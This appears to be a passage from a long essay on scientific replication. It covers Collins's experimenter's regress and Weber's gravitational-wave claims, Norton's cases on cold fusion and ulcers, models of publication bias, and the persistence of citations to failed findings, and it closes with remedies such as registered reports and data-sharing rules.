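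Collins interviewed the physicists during the dispute and asked how they could justify this conclusion. To learn whether such strong waves reach the Earth, they needed a good detector, meaning one that registers waves if they are there and nothing if they are not. But to know whether a detector was good, they already had to know whether the waves were there. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress.

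The critics' detectors were not exact copies of Weber's, and Collins noted that other physicists had criticised all but one of six negative experiments, so a supporter of Weber could have decided that the critics had built poor detectors. Collins thought that physicists escaped the circle by negotiation, influenced by their careers, reputations and interests. He thought Garwin's forceful rhetoric was decisive because it encouraged others to doubt Weber's results instead of their own.

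The regress does not arise when people can recognise success independently. Collins also followed a scientist named Harrison, who struggled to build a working copy of a type of gas laser despite his experience and expert contacts. Nobody took his early failures as evidence that such lasers didn't work. Everyone agreed that a working one could vaporise concrete, so Harrison could tell when he had succeeded.

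### Franklin's reply

Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher of science, replied that physicists have ways to test an instrument without first settling the disputed question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), which he co-wrote, sets out several:

- **Calibration.** A new spectrometer, which separates light into its colours, should reproduce the known pattern for hydrogen.
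- **Known artefacts.** If a chemist has to mix a sample with oil, the oil's own pattern should also appear in the results.
- **Eliminating errors.** Scientists who reported electric discharges in Saturn's rings first ruled out faulty transmission, lightning and dust.

Weber's critics used similar methods. They put pulses of known energy into their bars and detected them. Weber could not detect such pulses, and neither could the critics when they used his method of analysis. The critics found no gravitational waves, even after they exchanged data and programs to check one another's work, applied Weber's preferred method to their own data, and searched for longer pulses in case they had been looking for the wrong kind.

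Collins objected that an artificial pulse is only a substitute for a gravitational wave. If real waves shook the bar differently, Weber's analysis might detect them even though it missed the pulse. Calibration does depend on assuming that the known signal resembles the unknown one.

Another of Weber's mistakes is harder to explain away. He reported coincidences between two detectors, but because of a mix-up over time zones, he had compared recordings made four hours apart. No plausible wave could have produced those coincidences, so his method must have been finding patterns in noise. A programming error had produced other false coincidences. One critic told Collins that Weber would try thousands of combinations of formulas and thresholds on the same data until a peak appeared. This second-hand account describes what psychologists now call p-hacking.

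Franklin and Collins (2016), in *Two Kinds of Case Study and a New Agreement*, found that they no longer disagreed about deep principles. Both now think that social factors play some part when scientists accept a result. They still disagree about what the physicists intended. They also disagree about how to study such episodes, since Collins relied on interviews and Franklin mostly on published papers. Their explanations are partly compatible. Garwin's rhetoric may help explain why opinion turned against Weber when it did, while the failed calibration and the impossible coincidences show that physicists had good reasons to change their minds.

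### Norton's four cases

The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general rule can determine what a successful or failed repeat proves. A rule would have to specify what counts as the same experiment, how many successes outweigh how many failures, and when to ignore the record. Norton (2021), in *Replicability of Experiment*, argues that scientists instead rely on background facts that differ from case to case. Some concern the conditions in which the effect would appear if it were real, and others concern anything else that could imitate or hide it. Repeating an experiment mainly tests the second kind, for example by showing that the result did not come from contaminated equipment in one laboratory.

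| Claim | What repeats found | What most scientists concluded | Background facts that decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bacterium causes stomach ulcers | Laboratories worldwide found the bacterium | The claim is true | Bacteria can live in stomach acid; contamination would not appear everywhere |
| Cold fusion produces heat | Five experiments found excess heat and 13 did not | The claim is false | Fusion on that scale would release far more neutrons |
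| No "ether wind" blows past the Earth | Dayton Miller found a wind | The claim is true, despite Miller | A real wind would change direction during the day; uneven temperatures can imitate one |
| Prayer by strangers heals patients | Some trials found a benefit | The trials do not support the claim | Nothing known about prayer gives reason to expect an effect on recovery statistics |

The ulcer case is the most straightforward. In 1983 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren reported finding *Helicobacter pylori* in stomach samples, including samples from every patient with an ulcer in the duodenum, just below the stomach. *The Lancet* could not find reviewers who believed their fuller account until another bacteriologist, Martin Skirrow, repeated the work and told the journal. By 1987 researchers on several continents had found the same bacterium, mainly in patients with inflamed stomachs. These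 repeats established an association, but not that the bacterium caused ulcers. Later trials in which antibiotics kept ulcers from returning were better evidence of causation.

In 1989 Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature by passing a current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Five positive experiments out of 18 might have justified a large research programme for such a valuable effect. But a US government panel noted that the two chemists had reported only about a billionth of the neutrons that fusion should have released while producing the heat they reported. Fleischmann and Pons hoped that their palladium electrode would squeeze deuterium atoms together, but deuterium atoms in palladium stay more than twice as far apart as those in an ordinary deuterium molecule. Supporters of cold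 fusion concluded from the same experiments that nuclear theory was incomplete.

Miller's experiment challenged one of the best-known null results in physics. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had found no sign of the ether, the medium that physicists then thought carried light. Miller repeated the experiment on Mount Wilson in California with a very sensitive apparatus, and in 1925 he reported an ether wind of 10 km per second. The physicist Hans Thirring noted that about 95% of the readings pointed north-west, although the Earth's rotation should have made the direction of a real wind move around the whole compass every day. Einstein suspected that temperature differences had caused the result, and thought a tenth of a degree would be enough. In 1955 Robert Shankland and colleagues reanalysed the data and traced the positive results to temperature. Physicists had discounted Miller's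 result for nearly 30 years before anyone identified the error in detail.

Prayer is the weakest of the four examples because the trials did not agree. Only two of the five trials in a 2000 review found a benefit, and a 2006 trial with 1,802 heart patients found none. Norton has a better example in a 2001 paper by the physician Leonard Leibovici. Leibovici randomly divided patients who had been treated for blood infections between 1990 and 1996, then arranged prayers for one group in 2000. That group had spent significantly less time in hospital, years before anyone prayed for them. Leibovici later said he wanted to know whether readers would believe a sound-looking study of something physically impossible. He thought they should not, because a trial cannot noticeably change an "infinitesimally low" prior probability.

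This is true of one trial but not of many. If the odds against an idea are a million to one, a significant result with 80% power improves them by a factor of 16, to 62,500 to one. Five independent successes would improve them by 16⁵, or about a million, and make the idea as likely as not. A sensible reader would first suspect that the five studies shared a flaw, so Norton's second kind of fact matters here too. Norton also rejects probability theory as a universal rule of inference, but the formula still shows where the two sides of a dispute differ. They may agree on the results and on how to update the odds, but start from different odds or disagree about which errors the studies share.

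*Replication is an epistemic principle in material theory of induction* (2025) makes a different criticism of Norton, arguing that scientists have accepted some facts solely because they replicated consistently, before anyone knew the background facts that would explain them. High-temperature superconductivity is a good example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the historian Friedrich Steinle. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller reported a material that conducted electricity without resistance at 35 kelvin (−238°C), contrary to accepted theory. Laboratories around the world repeated the result, and the two won a Nobel Prize the next year, although physicists still lack an adequate theory of the effect. Norton could answer that physicists already knew how to measure electrical resistance. They had no such trusted way to measure the waves Weber was looking for.

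### When an unnoticed difference is a fair defence

When a repeat disagrees with the original study, the original researchers can almost always find some difference between the two. Sometimes the difference matters. Lewis and Frank's work on learning categories showed that an effect can grow when replicators match the original materials more closely. But when the Many Labs 5 team corrected the procedures that original researchers had objected to in ten replications, the results barely changed.

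Frances Rauscher initially offered a fair version of this defence for the "Mozart effect". In 1993 she and her colleagues reported that students did better on spatial tasks after listening to a Mozart sonata. When other researchers found no benefit, Rauscher replied that they had tested the ability to recognise shapes, whereas the effect concerned tasks that involve transforming an object in the mind. This was a specific difference that others could test. In 1999 Kenneth Steele and colleagues used a paper-folding task of the kind Rauscher had in mind and still found no benefit.

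Some supporters of cold fusion defend it with a claim that nobody can test. In a 2007 book, Edmund Storms wrote that researchers had duplicated the basic claims hundreds of times, but that "the required conditions are not known" and the effect appears only when a lucky combination occurs. If so, no failed experiment can count against it, because the experimenter may have been unlucky. Other supporters say more specifically that the palladium must absorb almost one deuterium atom per palladium atom. A team funded by Google reported in 2019 that it had found no evidence of cold fusion, though it had great difficulty loading the metal that heavily.

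These cases suggest a way to tell a reasonable explanation from an excuse:

1. The defender names the difference precisely enough for someone else to create or remove it.
2. The defender checks it against the existing studies. If the effect also appeared in studies without the supposedly essential condition, the explanation has already failed.
3. Before anyone collects new data, the defender says what result would count against the explanation.
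4. One laboratory then runs the experiment both with and without the condition, assigning participants at random.

Suppose a repeat of the walking experiment fails, and the psychologist points out that her students walked outdoors while the new ones used a treadmill. The replicators could assign students to walk or sit, either outdoors or indoors. If walking adds two words outdoors and none indoors, they would need about 200 students in each of the four groups, or 800 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference between the locations. An ordinary test of the original effect needs 200 in total. They could first repeat only the outdoor version, which takes fewer students. If walking doesn't help there either, the location cannot explain the failure.

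If the explanation passes its test, the psychologist can still claim that walking outdoors improves memory, but no longer that walking in general does.

Brian Earp and David Trafimow show how repeated failures should lower even a committed supporter's confidence. In their example, described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the supporter starts out thinking a result is 50 times more likely to be true than false. Each failed repeat is only 50% to 80% as likely if the result is true as it would be if the result were false. After ten failures, the odds that the result is true fall from 50:1 to about 0.54:1, so the supporter should think it is probably false.

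Blaming failures on unknown conditions slows this process. If the supporter believes that a real effect shows up in only one attempt in ten, a failure is 90% likely if the effect is real and about 97.5% likely if it is not. Ten failures then reduce the odds only from 50 to 1 to about 22 to 1. If the supporter had expected the effect to appear in 80% of attempts, three failures would have reduced the odds to less than even. This defence also concedes that the effect will usually fail to appear for anyone who relies on it.

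### Objections to replication as a universal standard

In *Re-Thinking Reproducibility as a Criterion for Research Quality*, the philosopher Sabina Leonelli (2018) objects to treating reproducibility as a measure of the quality of all research. She distinguishes six kinds of research by how much control researchers have over their materials and surroundings. Programmers have the most control, so they can rerun software on the same data and expect the same output. In clinical trials, researchers can expect similar patterns but not identical numbers. Biologists who study mice have less control, and they may repeat an experiment in order to find out what makes the result change. Archaeologists often work with unique remains, so they can ask only whether another skilled person would have drawn similar conclusions from the same material. Doctors who write case reports are in a similar position.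 Anthropologists who live with the people they study expect different observers to notice different things, so they describe their own circumstances for readers to take into account.

A well-known disagreement in anthropology illustrates the last kind. In 1930, Robert Redfield described the Mexican village of Tepoztlán as harmonious, but Oscar Lewis, who studied it in the 1940s, found suspicion and conflict. The village had changed in the meantime, but Redfield later suggested that their accounts also differed because he had asked what the villagers enjoyed and Lewis had asked what they suffered from. Readers who count Lewis's study as a failed replication would miss most of what they can learn by comparing the two.

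Leonelli also warns that demanding exact repetition can make experiments worse. Researchers who want their protocols to look general may leave out details that can change the results, such as their mice's food, bedding and lighting. Collins would keep replication as an ideal even where scientists cannot achieve it. Leonelli disagrees and prefers to compare evidence from different methods or choose a standard that suits the project.

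Sikorski and Andreoletti (2023) argue in *Epistemic Functions of Replicability in Experimental Sciences* that replication is always useful. Another experiment adds evidence whatever its outcome, and close and loose repeats can rule out different errors. They limit their argument to experiments, so it doesn't answer Leonelli's point about archaeology or anthropology. Even if every replication is useful, some may not be worth the cost, since the same money might pay for a better study. But a psychologist who could easily repeat an experiment can't use Leonelli's argument as a reason not to.

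Another objection is that psychologists often don't know what they are repeating. Feest (2019), in *Why Replication Is Overrated*, gives the example of an experiment on the effect of listening to a Mozart sonata. The piece is by Mozart, fast, and in a major key, and any of these features could affect the listener. Repeating the experiment exactly may confirm that there is an effect without revealing which feature causes it. Using a different piece or test does not automatically help, because the researcher must assume that both versions involve the same effect, which is the point in question. Feest therefore thinks psychologists should spend more effort exploring possible errors of this kind. Irvine (2021), in *The Role of Replication Studies in Theory Building*, similarly argues that much of psychology lacks the developed theory that good replications require.

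One later experiment did what Feest recommends. In 2001 William Thompson and colleagues compared a lively Mozart sonata with a slow, sad piece by Albinoni. Only the Mozart improved performance on a spatial task, and the benefit disappeared when they allowed for the listeners' mood and alertness. An exact repeat with the same sonata could not have shown this. But exploring what causes an effect wastes time if there is no effect, and in SCORE about half of the papers failed to replicate. When the original evidence is weak, a close repeat with a large sample is a sensible first step, and other experiments can follow.

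A field's replication rate doesn't equal the proportion of its claims that are true. If every claim in a field is true but the repeats have only 40% power, about 40% of its findings will replicate. Another field could replicate about 90% of its findings even though every claim is false, if a shared flaw in the measure produces a positive result 90% of the time. To interpret either rate, a reader needs to know the power of the studies and how independent their methods were. A low rate is still a reason to investigate, because it means either that many claims are false or that the studies are too weak to support them.

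### How far Chang's approach helps

Collins's regress closely resembles the circle that Chang found in the history of the thermometer, and Collins introduced the regress with the example of measuring a liquid's temperature. Chang proposed escaping the circle by starting with several uncertified instruments, checking them for consistency, as Regnault did, and using the results to build better ones.

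Weber's critics could not simply copy this approach. Thermometry could start from people's sense of hot and cold, but nobody can feel a gravitational wave. Agreement between detectors is also less informative when they all find nothing, because broken detectors would find nothing too. The calibration pulses addressed this problem by showing that the critics' detectors could register a disturbance of a known size, which made their null results informative.

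Physicists then revised their instruments, as Chang describes. Some cooled the bars to reduce vibrations from heat, while others developed detectors that use lasers to compare the lengths of two long arms. In September 2015 two laser detectors in the United States, about 3,000 km apart, recorded the same signal within a hundredth of a second. The signal matched the pattern general relativity predicts for two merging black holes. The discovery did not vindicate Weber, since the signal was far too weak for his bars to detect.

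The teams had also calibrated their methods in a more demanding way. In 2010 a few members secretly added a false signal to the data. Their colleagues found it and drafted a paper announcing a discovery before learning that the signal was artificial. The exercise tested the whole process, including the scientists' judgement, without requiring anyone to know whether real waves were present.

A determined individual can still refuse to concede, as Weber's case shows, and the process can take decades. It also works only if researchers are willing to change their instruments and can find a known signal to test them with. Psychologists can often find such a signal. In a repeat of the walking experiment, an extra group could sit still but study the word list twice, which reliably improves recall. If the test detects that benefit but none from walking, critics will find it harder to blame the word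 list or a careless assistant. If it detects neither, the replicators should improve the test before drawing any conclusion about walking.

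## Whether later evidence changes what scientists cite and believe

Suppose the replicators run this improved experiment and find that walking does not help. Their result will correct the original claim only if they publish it, other psychologists come across it, and those psychologists change what they write and do.

Many repeated studies are never published. *Revisiting the Replication Study Design Used in Computing Education Research* (2026) found that replications remained a small and stable share of the field's published papers over seven years, although many researchers said they repeated studies in their own teaching and research. They worried that a contradictory result would bring extra scrutiny, defensive reviewers and professional risk.

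### How unpublished results turn a false claim into a fact

Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, modelled how publication bias affects which claims researchers accept. They call a claim "canonized" when researchers take it for granted and stop testing it, whether or not it is true. In their model, researchers test one claim repeatedly, and each published result raises or lowers readers' belief in it. Readers accept the claim if their belief rises above an upper threshold and reject it if their belief falls below a lower one. They update by the odds formula, but assume they have seen every result.

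Say that walking has no effect on memory, and that each study has a power of 60% and a false positive rate of 20%, values that Nissen and colleagues use in one illustration. A positive result multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.2 = 3, and a null result multiplies them by 0.4/0.8 = ½. Readers start at 50%, accept the claim above 95% and reject it below 5%. Ten studies produce two false positives, the expected number:

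| Study | Result | Belief if researchers publish everything | Belief if they publish only positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Null | 33% | 50% |
| 2 | Positive | 60% | 75% |
| 3 to 5 | Three nulls | 16% | 75% |
| 6 | Positive | 36% | 90% |
| 7 to 10 | Four nulls | 3% | 90% |

Readers reject the claim after the tenth study if every result is published. If only positive results are published, one more false positive will raise readers' belief in the claim to 96%, which should take only about five more studies.

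Readers could avoid the mistake if they knew how many null results went unpublished. If one in ten null results were published, a published positive result should multiply the odds that the hypothesis is true by only 1.3, and a published null result should divide them by 4.6. But researchers can rarely estimate how strong publication bias is in their field.

The average published result can raise or lower belief in a false claim, depending on how often journals publish null results. In the walking example, the formula requires nulls to be about 40% as likely to reach print as positives for belief to fall. With 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, about 9% is enough. If p-hacking raises the real false positive rate to 25% while readers still assume 5%, the requirement rises to about 59%. Nissen and colleagues cite a 2008 analysis of antidepressant trials registered with the FDA. Journals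 had published 37 of the 38 positive trials as positive, but only three of the 24 negative trials (13%) as negative, and they presented another five negative trials as positive. A rate of 13% might be just enough for studies with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, but not if p-hacking has raised that rate to 25%.

Demanding more evidence before accepting a claim may not stop scientists from accepting false ones. If the average published result raises belief in a false claim, more results make scientists more likely to accept it.

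In the model by Nissen and colleagues, readers rarely reject true claims. Null results may also become easier to publish once most people believe a claim, because they are then more surprising, and this could be a natural safeguard against false claims. Evolutionary ecologists saw something similar with the hypothesis that animals prefer symmetrical mates. The first papers all reported strong associations, and null results became more common later. When Nissen and colleagues made null results easier to publish as belief in a claim grew, far fewer false claims became accepted.

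### How many repeats a claim needs

*Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery* (McElreath and Smaldino, 2015) models a scientific community that tests new hypotheses and retests old ones. The model scores each hypothesis by its tally, the number of published positive results minus published negative ones.

In their optimistic scenario, 10% of new hypotheses are true, studies have 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, and most results are published. One successful repeat, which brings a claim's tally to two, is then enough to make the claim more likely true than false. In the pessimistic scenario, one new hypothesis in 1,000 is true, power is 60%, the false positive rate is 10%, and many negative results and replications go unpublished. A claim then needs a tally of at least five to be more likely true than false. Replicating more often hardly changes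 the probability that a claim with a given tally is true, but it allows more claims to reach a high tally.

McElreath and Smaldino also concluded that leaving null results from tests of *new* ideas unpublished did little harm and sometimes helped. If most new ideas are false, publishing every null result leads replicators to waste effort on many ideas that nobody believed anyway.

Nissen and colleagues think this advantage may come from judging claims by the tally alone, meaning positive results minus null results. The tally is −1 for a single null result, but also for four nulls and three positives. With 30% power and a 5% false positive rate, the single null lowers belief in a claim from 50% to 42%, while the seven results raise it to 98%. A reader who knows both counts never benefits from missing data. McElreath and Smaldino acknowledge that their model leaves out the effort researchers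 waste by repeating one another's unpublished failures.

The more important case here is failed replications of published claims. In both models, hiding them makes a positive record less trustworthy. McElreath and Smaldino found that publishing them helps even when they have less power than the original studies.

### What happens to citations

Researchers can check whether scientists notice a failed replication by tracking how they cite the original paper afterward. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) followed 80 papers from three large replication projects covering psychology, economics, and studies in *Nature* and *Science*. Papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that succeeded. The gap was about 16 citations a year, and it did not change significantly after the replications were published.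 Only 12% of later citations of the failed papers acknowledged the failure.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers apply lower standards to interesting results. Experts betting in prediction markets had doubted many of the papers that failed to replicate, so at least some people in the field could see the weaknesses. But the data cannot show why the journals accepted these papers.

Other studies disagree about whether citations fall after a failed replication. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* found little sign of adjustment across 95 replications. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* estimated a fall of 5% to 9% across 98 articles, which was not distinguishable from zero. It also found that fewer than 3% of the articles citing an original study cited its replication. These two studies and part of Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's rely on the Open Science Collaboration's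 2015 project, so they are not independent. That project also reported its 100 replications in a single article, where a researcher looking up one experiment could easily miss the relevant result.

A larger study, *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023), did find an effect. It examined 228 papers that had failed to replicate and estimated an average citation decline of 14% over 14 years, with the loss growing over time. Paul Connor, one of its authors, told Times Higher Education that the most plausible explanation is that news of a failure spreads gradually. All of the estimated declines are modest, and the 14% is compatible with the smaller estimates, which came from fewer papers and shorter periods.

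Citation counts do not separate citations that endorse a claim from those that criticise it. For *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* (2021), Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues therefore read about 600 articles that cited five original studies. The replications that contradicted these studies had samples 23 to 211 times as large. For one of the five, the 1998 experiment on ego depletion, 79% of citations were favourable in the year before its 23-laboratory replication and 77% were favourable afterwards. In 2019, only 18% of the articles citing the experiment also cited the replication.

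Scientists responded somewhat more strongly to the replication of a 1988 study, which claimed that people find cartoons funnier when they hold a pen in their teeth, which makes them smile. The share of citations that were favourable fell from 88% to 78%, and the share of articles that also cited the replication rose from 13% to 41%.

A researcher may have good reasons to keep trusting an original study. The ego-depletion replication, for example, left out part of the classic task. But of 60 articles that cited both studies and still favoured the original, only 31 gave any reason. Across all the articles that defended an original study, 45 of the 58 arguments pointed to a difference in method or circumstances. Such arguments should be tested, as in the outdoor walking example, and citing the replication without addressing it does not test them.

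### Contradicted claims in medicine

Two large studies in 1993 found that people who took vitamin E had around 40% less heart disease. In 2000 a large randomised trial called HOPE found no benefit. Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis (2007), in *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature*, sampled articles that cited the 1993 studies:

| Year | Favourable to vitamin E | Equivocal | Unfavourable |
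|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 77% | 21% | 2% |
| 2001 | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| 2005 | 50% | 16% | 34% |

Five years after HOPE, half of the citing articles still supported the claim. Older refutations had been no more effective. In 2006, a decade after trials had found that beta-carotene does not prevent cancer, 62.5% of the articles citing an influential 1981 review still favoured beta-carotene. All of the favourable articles were in specialist journals.

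These percentages overstate how many researchers still believed in vitamin E, because those who lose interest in a claim usually stop citing it. In 2006 the two vitamin E papers received only 20% as many citations as in 1997, while other papers from the same journal and year received 55% as many. If half of the citations in 2006 were favourable, then for every 77 favourable citations in 1997 there were about 10 in 2006. Most of medicine had lost interest in the claim by then, and a disproportionate share of the remaining citations came from its defenders.

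Citations may also pass on a claim without its qualifications. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (2025) found that researchers described an original finding less accurately when they also cited an intermediary paper that discussed it. If the intermediary paper had described the finding inaccurately, they tended to do so too. A failed replication can get lost in this way.

Software that searches the literature could repeat the same omission on a larger scale. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI system asked to suggest ways of improving self-control. If it retrieves mostly older papers, it will find consistently positive results on ego depletion. A second system might then cite the first one's output as evidence, making the claim appear to have independent support even though nobody has run a new experiment. *Dead Science Walking* does not measure how often this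 happens.

### Whether psychologists change their minds

Scientists may doubt a claim long before they change how they cite it, so some researchers have asked them directly what they believe. *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (2021) describes a study of 1,096 psychologists. They read summaries of experiments that several laboratories were about to repeat, estimated the size of each effect, and gave the probability that it was larger than d = 0.1. They later saw the replication results and gave new estimates.

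The psychologists shifted their beliefs towards the new evidence about as far as they had predicted, but less than a statistical model implied they should if they trusted the replications. They showed no sign of becoming more critical of a replication when it conflicted with their existing beliefs, and people with a personal stake in a finding showed no sign of resisting more.

That is much more encouraging than the citation record, though people may behave better when they know they are being studied. Hardwicke and colleagues also point out that a researcher defending her own work in public has more to lose than the participants did. But the participants, unlike most authors, were shown the replication result. Together with the low rates at which authors cite replications, this suggests that much of the failure to correct citations and beliefs comes from researchers not noticing the results.

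### A retraction in replication research

Research on replication needs correcting too. In November 2023 John Protzko and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that four laboratories had discovered 16 effects and repeated one another's work using large samples, preregistration and open materials. The replications succeeded 86% of the time, and the effects were 97% of their original size when another laboratory repeated them. The Center for Open Science, whose executive director was a co-author, presented the six-year project as evidence that social science can achieve high rigour.

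In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer objected that the project was originally meant to study whether merely investigating a phenomenon changes it, rather than to measure replicability. The team had not preregistered its analyses of replicability, although the paper they criticized said it had. The journal investigated for more than seven months and retracted the criticized paper in September 2024. In its notice, the journal cited the false statements about preregistration, measures and analyses chosen by people who already knew the data, and incomplete reporting.

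Jessica Hullman (2024), in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, describes another problem she found as a reviewer for the investigation. The laboratories ran pilot studies before their main tests, and the paper was inconsistent about whether the pilot or the main test counted as the original discovery. The distinction matters because an idea that has passed a pilot is already more likely to be true, so screening alone could produce much of a high replication rate. The project also had no comparison group of laboratories that worked without the rigorous practices, so it could not show that those practices raised the replication rate.

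The retraction removes one piece of evidence that preregistration and large samples help, but it does not show that they fail to help. The episode is mixed evidence of how well science corrects itself. Two reviewers had raised the missing information about the pilots before publication, and the paper was published anyway. But critics could compare the paper with the original plans because the team had put its project files online, and few papers get that much scrutiny.

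### What the remedies have achieved

Registered reports address the problem at publication. A journal reviews the study plan before anyone collects data and promises to publish the result whatever it is. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a 2021 comparison by Anne Scheel and colleagues, in which 96% of 152 standard psychology papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of 71 registered reports.

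The 96% rate is hard to explain without selection. Even if every hypothesis were true and researchers published everything, their studies would need 96% power to reach it. One would expect a rate of 44% if about half of the hypotheses were true and studies had 80% power. But researchers may choose registered reports for claims they already doubt, including replications, so the format may not account for the whole difference.

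A plan also helps only if researchers follow it or say where they did not. The Transmitter reports that Peter Clayson's team reviewed 385 preregistered studies and registered reports that measure the brain's electrical responses. Of these, 92 had led to published papers, and only 15 of those fully followed their plans.

Removing selective reporting would not by itself make results easy to repeat. Vu and Faridani show that replicators who base their sample size on an unbiased estimate will still have less power than they intended, on average. Suppose they aim for 90% power. Their real power is about 58% if the estimate is 50% too high and nearly 100% if it is 50% too low, for an average of 79%. Vu and Faridani therefore want journals to reward replications as well as reduce selective reporting.

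Replicators can be rewarded with money or academic credit. The Dutch research council set aside €3 million for replications in 2016, and the US National Institutes of Health has since started its own programme. The Replication Games, organised by the economist Abel Brodeur and colleagues, bring teams together for workshops and make participants co-authors of a joint paper. Such schemes increase the supply of replications, but the citation studies suggest that a replication few people notice will have little influence.

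Journal rules requiring data and code have produced the clearest measured improvement. *Management Science* adopted such a rule in 2019, and Miloš Fišar and colleagues later organised more than 700 reviewers to check nearly 500 of its articles. Before the rule, 12% of articles came with the necessary files, and reviewers could largely reproduce 55% of those, or about 7% of all articles. Under the rule, they could largely reproduce 68% of all articles, and most failures involved data they could not get. As in computing, such checks improve only reproduction.

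Fewer remedies address scientists' failure to notice replications. Vu and Faridani suggest that leading journals publish short summaries of the replication evidence on influential studies, and that authors cite replications alongside the originals. The reference manager Zotero has warned users about retracted papers in their libraries since 2019, and Hardwicke and colleagues imagine a similar alert for replications. It would be harder to build, because someone has to judge whether a new study tests the same claim. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy note that papers lose a significant share of their citations after a retraction. A retraction notice appears on the paper itself, but retraction is also a much harsher verdict than a failed replication, so an alert about replications might have a smaller effect.
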